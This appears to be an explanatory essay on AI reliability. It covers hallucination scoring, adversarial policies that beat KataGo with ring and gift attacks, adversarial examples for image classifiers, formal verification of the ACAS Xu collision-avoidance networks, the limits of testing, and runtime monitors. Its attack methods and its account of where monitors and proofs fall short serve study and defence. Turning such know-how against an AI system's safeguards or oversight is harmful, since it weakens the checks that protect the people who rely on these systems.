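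Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. These figures imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%.

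A low rate alone is little evidence of knowledge, since a model that always abstained would score 0%. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, 1%, with only about a billion weights.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. One comparison is between Claude Fable 5.2 and a hypothetical cautious model that answers 50% of the questions correctly, answers 2% wrongly, and abstains on the other 48%, which gives it a hallucination rate of 4%.

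| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 50 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 |

With a penalty of 3, they are almost equal. Claude Fable 5.2 might do better at the higher penalties if the questions included them, because it could then abstain more often.

The best models have improved quickly. When the test began in November 2025, the leading models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026, the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis's list was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The newer version of the test is harder for most models, so scores on it understate the progress.

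At least one prominent ranking now gives credit for abstaining. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of a model's overall score, and avoiding hallucinations counts for another 5%. But this formula can lower a model's score when the model learns more and makes no new errors. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned enough of the answers it now leaves out or only half gives to raise its accuracy from 79% to 80%, it would still get 12% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers would make up 12/20 of its failures instead of 12/21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its overall score, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14. A penalty for each wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose, does not have this flaw.

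## Go programs that beat professionals and lose to weak opponents

A language model can avoid inventing a fact by declining to answer, but a Go program has to choose a move in whatever position its opponent creates. The opponent may be looking for positions that the program misjudges. Researchers call an input adversarial if someone has designed or chosen it to cause an error. The rare strings in the one-bit memory task aren't adversarial, because they turn up by chance. Go is a good test of whether training can remove errors once people find them, because researchers have attacked and repaired the same program several times.

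### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Touching stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. When each player is trying to capture the other's group, the player whose group has more liberties usually succeeds.

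KataGo is an open-source Go program created by David Wu. Its neural network takes a position and outputs the most plausible next moves and each player's chance of winning. The program then explores promising moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and revises its choice. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026, Wu describes training as a feedback loop. The program plays against itself, the network learns to predict the moves the search favored, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

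### Training an opponent to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. They estimated that KataGo with 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best human players. Their program could only make legal moves, but during training it could query a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The opponent started from random weights and played against versions of KataGo that did not learn from the games. It would have learned little from losing every game, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

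The first opponent Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. KataGo passed while stray enemy stones remained in its territory, the opponent passed too, and the game ended. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo got no points for those areas, and lost. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

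They trained again, against the version with the rule, and the new opponent found a different weakness. It also beat the ordinary KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rates come from 50 games each, so either could be off by ten percentage points or more. Still, more search clearly did not solve the problem, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

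This opponent took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo, but it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily.

### The group that KataGo misjudges

The opponent first builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones. The opponent then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

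Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and carried it out without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. Others have since beaten several more programs the same way.

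Wu suggested an explanation in a 2023 comment on *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers update each point on the board from the points next to it. Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's liberties. This works if the group has ends, but in a ring the total can go round again, so that the network counts the same liberties twice.

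Suppose a ring has 6 liberties and the group attacking it has 8. The ring will lose the race. But if the program counts around the ring twice, it gets 12 liberties, which makes the ring seem safe.

When Wu edited misjudged positions to break the ring, the error consistently disappeared, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. Small rings didn't cause the error, since they occur in almost every game and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000, so a faulty count would hardly hurt the network's performance in training. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right.

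Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on a position containing a ring with its activity on one in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to layer 25 and then differed strongly in a few parts of layer 26. Later training on ring positions changed the same parts. These results narrow down where the error arises, but do not confirm that the network counts liberties in the way Wu described.

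Wu, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, wrote that he had tested other programs' networks a couple of years earlier and found that they also misjudged such groups. The opponent was the first program to seek out these positions.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using adversarial training, which means training a network on inputs that cause it to make errors. They started 0.08% of its training games from positions with dangerous rings. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a KataGo with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of its games against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

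Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly.

- **Training on known positions.** They used KataGo's own later networks, which had trained on more ring positions. The original opponent never beat them.
- **Repeated rounds.** They trained KataGo against the opponent, then the opponent against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier opponents.
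- **A different kind of network.** They replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, in which any point on the board can affect any other within one layer. The original opponent beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

None of the defences withstood opponents trained specifically against them:

| Defence | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
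| Known positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Rows for the same defence involve different opponents, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of more search. But more search did help against the same opponent. The opponent that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. The one that won 81% after nine rounds won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

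The new opponents also took little computing to train. The one that won 81% took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat. Within the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could train on.

All but one of the winning strategies in the table used a ring. The exception, which produced the 91%, was the gift attack, as Tseng and colleagues called it. In this attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, expecting to capture one back. But the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, as *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains. The opponent uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had seemed lost.

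Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reported that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the version of the superko rule, although the network receives the rule as part of its input. The version almost never affects the result, so training did little to teach the network to use it. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so a deeper search finds it more easily than the danger to a ring.

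### Why the repair did not spread

The transformer also failed, so the error does not require a purely convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues thought the likely cause was training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents with its own blind spots. The program might settle into a strategy that works against copies of itself, and training might not push it to explore others. This resembles a local optimum, except that the "loss surface" changes whenever the opponent does.

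A separate experiment suggests that self-play is not necessary for this weakness either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes two networks trained on a million games between strong human players. In games that started from positions with a ring, the original opponent beat the purely convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers 23.9% of the time. The network's design therefore makes some difference, though the researchers did not train a new opponent against the mixed network.

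Large rings in danger are very rare in both self-play games and human games, which explains why a network could learn a faulty rule about them. According to Wu, thousands of extra examples did not correct the rule everywhere because ring positions vary so much. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be alive or dead, either group can have many liberties or few, and other groups can be in the race. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations. People who grasp that a ring can be captured can apply the idea to most of these, but the network seems to need examples of many of them.

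By the time of the 2026 interview, extra examples had fixed KataGo's judgment of the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu told Go Magic that as a research problem "the issue is still unsolved", because some combinations of features would still fool the network.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results for rings. Although the new network is much stronger than the earlier transformer, the earlier one's losses are a reason not to assume that the new design has solved the problem.

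### Small changes to pictures

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Someone who can query a network can often find a tiny change to a picture that alters its label, such as the one-pixel change that switched a label from "taxi" to "dog". *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) includes a picture of an ox that a network labels "traffic light" after small changes to some of its pixels.

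Many defences against such changes worked only until someone designed a better attack. Shafahi and colleagues cite a single pair of studies that broke a whole series of defences presented at one conference in 2018. Adversarial training has lasted better. For each training picture x, the computer looks for the small change δ that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. In symbols, training tries to minimise

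average over pictures of [ the largest loss(x + δ) for any δ within the allowed size ]

Finding the exact worst change is usually too hard, so in practice training uses a strong attack to approximate it.

One standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of about 74% accuracy under attack, with a network that got about 94% of unchanged pictures right. They estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some of the changes obscured the object. This still leaves a large gap between the network and people, after a decade of work on a very simple set of pictures.

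### Patterns that people do not use

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that these errors come from patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. A network trained only for accuracy will use it, and an attacker can then add the texture to a picture of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

To test this, they took training pictures and changed each one slightly so that a network gave it a randomly chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the changed pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the new training data looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet the new network correctly classified about 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. The small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of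 the labelled objects.

This explains why one attack can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures pick up the same patterns. It does not explain every case. In a reply the same year, Nakkiran produced adversarial pictures that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

### Why errors can be close to almost everything

Another explanation does not depend on special patterns. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The spheres had the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each input was a list of 500 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space.

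After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a deliberate search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

The geometric argument shows why rare errors can be so close to most points:

1. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction one calls north, nearly all points lie close to the equator.
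2. Suppose that a network misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The arrangement that keeps these errors as far as possible from the other points is a single round cap at one pole.
3. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down only to a latitude of about 78°. In 500 dimensions so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must reach down to about 6°.
4. Most points are near the equator, so most of them are a short distance from the cap.

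For a sphere in n dimensions and an error rate μ, the greatest possible average distance to an error is approximately

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the height that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability μ. For 500 dimensions this gives:

| Error rate | Greatest average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

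For the typical distance to the nearest error to double from 0.10 to 0.21, the error rate must be 10,000 times lower. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and whenever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the greatest possible for that rate. On this task, the only way to move errors much further from most points is therefore to have fewer of them.

Shafahi and colleagues proved a related result that does not require the network to make any errors on ordinary inputs. Take a class of objects to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half. Widening their region by a small distance ε makes it cover almost the whole sphere, so hardly any room is left for points of the class that are more than ε from another label. A random member of the class is either misclassified or within ε of a point with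 another label, with a probability of at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

V measures how concentrated the class is. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the sphere, and 100 if some part of the sphere has 100 times its even share.

### Whether the argument applies to photographs

With n = 500, ε = 0.2 and V = 1, the formula gives 99.997%. But if V is above about 34,000, it gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Photographs are extremely concentrated. Randomly chosen pixels look like static, so pictures of oxen occupy a minute part of the space of possible pictures.

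Photographs of each object can all be far from the boundary if they lie deep inside the region with the right label. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises this objection, and *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives examples on a sphere in 100 dimensions where a classifier is robust to small changes once both classes are concentrated in small regions.

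Human vision is another reason for doubt. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers every classifier, including a person sorting pictures. If its conditions held for photographs, tiny changes would make people see a traffic light instead of an ox. They usually don't, so a classifier that resists most such changes is possible, even if nobody knows how to train one. Shafahi and colleagues themselves concluded that how the data is distributed matters more than the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says the geometry of spheres is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

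### Average error and worst-case error

Ordinary training minimises average error, so each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose that one in 1,000 Go games against normal opponents contains a dangerous ring, and that KataGo loses all of those games. The rings would raise its loss rate against these opponents by at most 0.1 percentage points. But KataGo could lose every game to an opponent who can always create a ring.

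One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres shows how the two kinds of error separate during training. In suitable coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and labels a point "outer" if the total is above 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere, so the total there is a weighted average of the α's. A random point gives some weight to all 500 of them. If they average 0.8, the total will be close to 0.8 and the label will be right, even if some α's are far too large. But an attacker can choose a point with nearly all its weight on an α of 1.2, and the network will label it "outer".

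The network is right everywhere only if every α is between 0.59 and 1. After it was trained on a million examples, well over half of the α values were outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started with every α inside the range. Further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps the network had errors that an attacker could find. These errors didn't come from training getting stuck in a bad local optimum, since it was still lowering the average loss, which it was designed to minimize.

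Training the same kind of network on 50 million fresh examples put every α in the right range. That eliminated its errors at all of the infinitely many points on both spheres. It worked because the network's form suited the task exactly, and enough examples could correct all 500 numbers.

Retraining KataGo has worked well against each fixed opponent and has taken few resources. It has worked much less well against opponents that keep learning, because correcting one kind of ring position does not reliably correct the others. A perfect record against old opponents also does not limit how often the program will err against a new one, who will choose different positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding attacks with fewer resources, so that training can cover many more of them, or letting the program keep learning during an attack. The passing trick was easier to stop permanently because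 a rule could forbid the losing move in every position where it mattered, but nobody has found such a rule for rings.

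## Aircraft collision avoidance and what proofs and tests can guarantee

Retraining KataGo corrected errors that people had found, but nobody could tell how many others remained. For a small enough network, a computer can sometimes prove that a particular error never occurs, even on inputs that nobody has tried. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

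ACAS Xu receives the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advice. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is necessary, or a weak (1.5° per second) or strong (3° per second) turn to the left or right.

The developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on the computers that regulators approve for aircraft. They then replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes. Each has 300 units that replace negative numbers with zero, and outputs a score for each possible advisory. The system issues the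 advisory with the lowest score.

Unlike the clock-arithmetic network, a collision avoidance network cannot be tested on every input, because distances and speeds vary continuously. An earlier method of certifying collision avoidance systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still miss an error between the tested points.

### Ten properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that the networks should have and presents a solver to check them. For each property, the solver searches for an input that violates it, and either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

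| | Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" is at most 1,500 | 45 | Holds for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not "clear" | 42 | Holds for all | 8 hours |
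| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is not "clear" | 42 | Holds for all | 3 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5 hours |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear" | 1 | Holds | 50 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
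| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advice is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Holds | 28 hours |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advice is "clear" (a different network from property 6) | 1 | Holds | 6 hours |

Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right, flying in almost the same direction. The solver found a case where the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to correct it.

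The 35 failures of property 2 turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn, they can give "clear" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The developers judged this acceptable, so the mistake was in the property rather than the networks.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether the kind of small adversarial changes that fool image classifiers could alter one network's advice. For one input, changing each number by up to 0.05 could alter it. For another, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 per number could.

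### A proof by hand

Take a network with two units:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. The simplest method is to work out the range of each unit separately. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, which can't happen.

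The remedy is to split the problem according to whether the first unit is on or off:

- **On:** x is between 0 and 1. Then −x is not positive, so the second unit outputs 0. The output is x, which is at most 1.
- **Off:** x is between −1 and 0. The first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

Katz and colleagues use this network as an example and write that its output always equals its input, but by their equations this is true only when x is not negative. A solver that checked the claim on the whole range would find a counterexample such as x = −1, where the output is 1.

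With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to reach an answer while checking only a tiny fraction of them. Reluplex does this by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may break the rule output = max(0, input) at some units, and repairs these units one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases, on and off, only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units often narrowed the ranges of possible values enough to settle whether each of the others was on or off. Property 1 took about 37,000 splits per network.

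General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, the best of five such solvers answered three within four hours. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

### Why exact checking is hard

Some networks will probably be too hard for any solver. Katz and colleagues showed this using a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each variable is true or false, and each rule has three parts, such as "A or B or not C". Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some choice of values satisfies every rule. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

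Any of these puzzles can become a network. Write true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not x" is 1 − x. For a rule with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

This is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all n rules. The total reaches n exactly when the inputs satisfy every rule, so proving that it never reaches n would prove that the puzzle has no solution.

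The network's inputs could also lie between 0 and 1, so the property has to exclude values such as 0.5. One way is to require that x − max(0, 2x − 1) equals 0, which is true only at 0 and 1. (The formula that Katz and colleagues give for this step does not exclude 0.5, but this one repairs the proof.)

A fast method for checking every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Counterexamples are easy to confirm by running the network on them. Problems with both features are called NP-complete. The result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may still be easy to check.

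### Replacing units with straight lines

Newer solvers save time by first solving an easier problem. Suppose that the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then the unit's output is never above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

max(0, z) ≤ u · (z − l) / (u − l)

In the two-unit network, this limits the first unit to at most (x + 1)/2 and the second to at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, which proves the property without any splitting. The separate ranges failed because they left out the units' shared dependence on x, which the lines include.

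The lines only limit the output, and at x = 0 they allow a value of 1 when the true value is 0. In a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer. If the final limit is too loose, the solver splits a unit or the range of an input, draws tighter lines for each half, and tries again. Graphics processors can handle many of these smaller problems at once.

These methods have made the ACAS Xu networks easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same ten properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks. Three solvers answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. One of them, PyRAT, proved property 1 for every network in one to three seconds, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks it finished. A deliberately simple solver that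 drew lines but never split answered only half of the 186 questions.

The totals also imply that property 7, which Reluplex had left open, is false. The network therefore sometimes advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

### The largest networks

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of questions. The 2026 competition had 13 solvers and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, came second.

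Here are the winner's results on four of the sets:

| Networks | Weights in each | Questions | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, and the questions about it covered changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole picture. Each proof covers only small changes to one picture. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but were harder to verify, partly because attention involves more complicated functions than max(0, ·). The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, far more than these solvers can handle.

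The competition also included 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, each with up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all of them, even though problems of this kind are what make checking networks hard in theory.

Training can make a network easier to check, but less accurate. One network trained this way classified 57% of the small CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 35% of the pictures, a solver proved that the answer was right and would stay right if each colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. The record accuracy under attacks that make changes of the same size is higher, at 74%, but it counts pictures on which the attacks failed, without proof that no other attack would succeed.

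### What a proof leaves out

A solver can only check a property that someone has written down. For ACAS Xu, engineers could compare the networks with a lookup table and specify the right advice for a given situation. Nobody can write a formula that determines whether a picture shows a dog. The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to a picture don't change its label, but a network that labels every picture "dog" also has this property.

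A proof also covers only the stated inputs. Property 3 applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4° of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying fast, so a proof of it doesn't cover an intruder at 1,400 feet.

Rounding can also make the network on the aircraft behave differently from the one in the proof. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). When two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, such a difference can change which one the network gives.

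The solver, Reluplex, also rounds its calculations. It measured the accumulated rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results. The 2026 results suggest that two of the 36 networks satisfy property 2, whereas Reluplex had found only one. If both tests used exactly the same property, one of the answers is wrong, possibly because of rounding.

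Solvers can also have ordinary bugs. In 2026, eight of the 13 solvers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. A solver called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the vision transformers, while no other solver reported more than 123. That may be a real advance, but these questions are a poor test for false proofs, because their designers had removed most of the pictures for which an attack succeeded. Ladner and colleagues want every solver to eventually output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

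Finally, an aircraft can still collide even if its network satisfies all its properties. A sensor may report the wrong distance, or the aircraft may respond too slowly. The advice might also alternate between left and right, so that each turn is reasonable on its own but the aircraft never moves away from the intruder. To rule this out, a proof has to cover how the network, the aircraft and the intruder behave together over time. Some solvers, including CORA and NNV, can analyse this combined system as well as single networks. Katz and colleagues left this analysis to future work.

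### How much testing can show

When a system is too large for a proof, the alternative is to test it and calculate what the results imply. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

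p ≈ 3/n

This gave the limit of 0.3% after 1,000 correct answers. If all 1.5 million simulated encounters had gone well, the limit would be two failures per million.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers need about three billion hours without a failure. Flying day and night, one aircraft would take 342,000 years to complete those hours, and 10,000 aircraft would take 34 years. A single failure in n hours raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, and if engineers then repair the system, the earlier hours tested a different version.

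In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used statistical calculations to argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that aircraft need. They put the usual requirement at a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a flight of one to ten hours. Littlewood likewise concluded, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that scientific evidence can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability.

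Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the rate at which testers found and fixed bugs in one program. Its failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Backup programs don't solve the problem either, because programs written by separate teams can share mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models from different companies similarly fail the same easy questions. If three programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail in the same hour only about three times in 100 million hours. But if the true rate of shared failures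 were once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal any.

Simulation can provide many more hours. A thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would simulate three billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that real-time systems could be sped up this much, but small networks run quickly on modern hardware. The value of the simulated hours then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

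The 3/n rule assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the tests. If engineers base their simulated encounters on today's air traffic and delivery drones later become common, the limit no longer applies. The limit also fails against an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as KataGo's losses showed. Running more tests in the same simulator doesn't help with either problem.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

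Engineers can also accept that a network will sometimes fail, and add a runtime monitor, a program that checks the network while it is in use. If the monitor detects a problem, it blocks the network's output and switches to a simpler fallback controller.

For property 8, the monitor could be a single rule. When the vertical separation is large, the previous advice was "weak left" and the other conditions are met, the monitor would replace any advice except "clear" and "weak left" with "clear". The combined system would then satisfy the property even though the network does not, and the rule is simple enough to check by hand. Another monitor could check the inputs and switch to the fallback when they leave the range that the proofs or tests covered.

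Testing a monitor takes as long as testing the whole system if engineers have to wait for failures to occur naturally. Suppose the network fails once in 100,000 hours, and the goal is at most one uncaught failure in a billion hours. The monitor can then miss only one failure in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, engineers would have to see it catch 30,000 failures without missing any, which again takes three billion hours. The monitor therefore saves testing only if engineers can produce realistic failures on purpose, or if the monitor is simple enough to be proved correct. The fallback also needs to be safe, and the monitor must react early enough for the fallback to take over.

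When no simple rule exists, a small network can act as the monitor. Two networks in the 2026 competition could filter what reaches a much larger language model. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other detects medical queries. Solvers checked 1,080 ranges of inputs, each built around a sentence and its rewordings, to see whether the network always recognised the sentence. The winning solver proved this for 418 ranges and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may not match any real sentence, because the ranges also contain points between the rewordings.

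### What European regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules for neural networks and other systems that learn from data. It opened its first formal proposal for consultation in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed the first proposal and a new edition of its guidance as proposed documents. They were therefore not yet binding requirements, but developers could already use them to prepare for certification.

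EASA's proposal covers two levels of AI, Level 1, where AI assists people, and Level 2, where people and AI work together (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). Unmanned Airspace describes it as technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The framework has four parts: an analysis of whether the system is trustworthy, assurance of how developers built and trained it, human factors, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. Developers also have to define the operating conditions for the learned component. Proofs and statistical limits both depend on this definition, because a proof applies to a stated set of inputs and a statistical limit applies to a stated distribution of them.

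Aircraft manufacturers are already trying out proofs for this purpose. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, gave the competition three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties to check include that small errors in the sensor readings barely change the estimate, and that the estimate moves in the expected direction when a reading changes. Seven solvers checked all 62 properties and found that 45 hold and 17 fail.

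## Getting a million steps right by voting over unreliable answers

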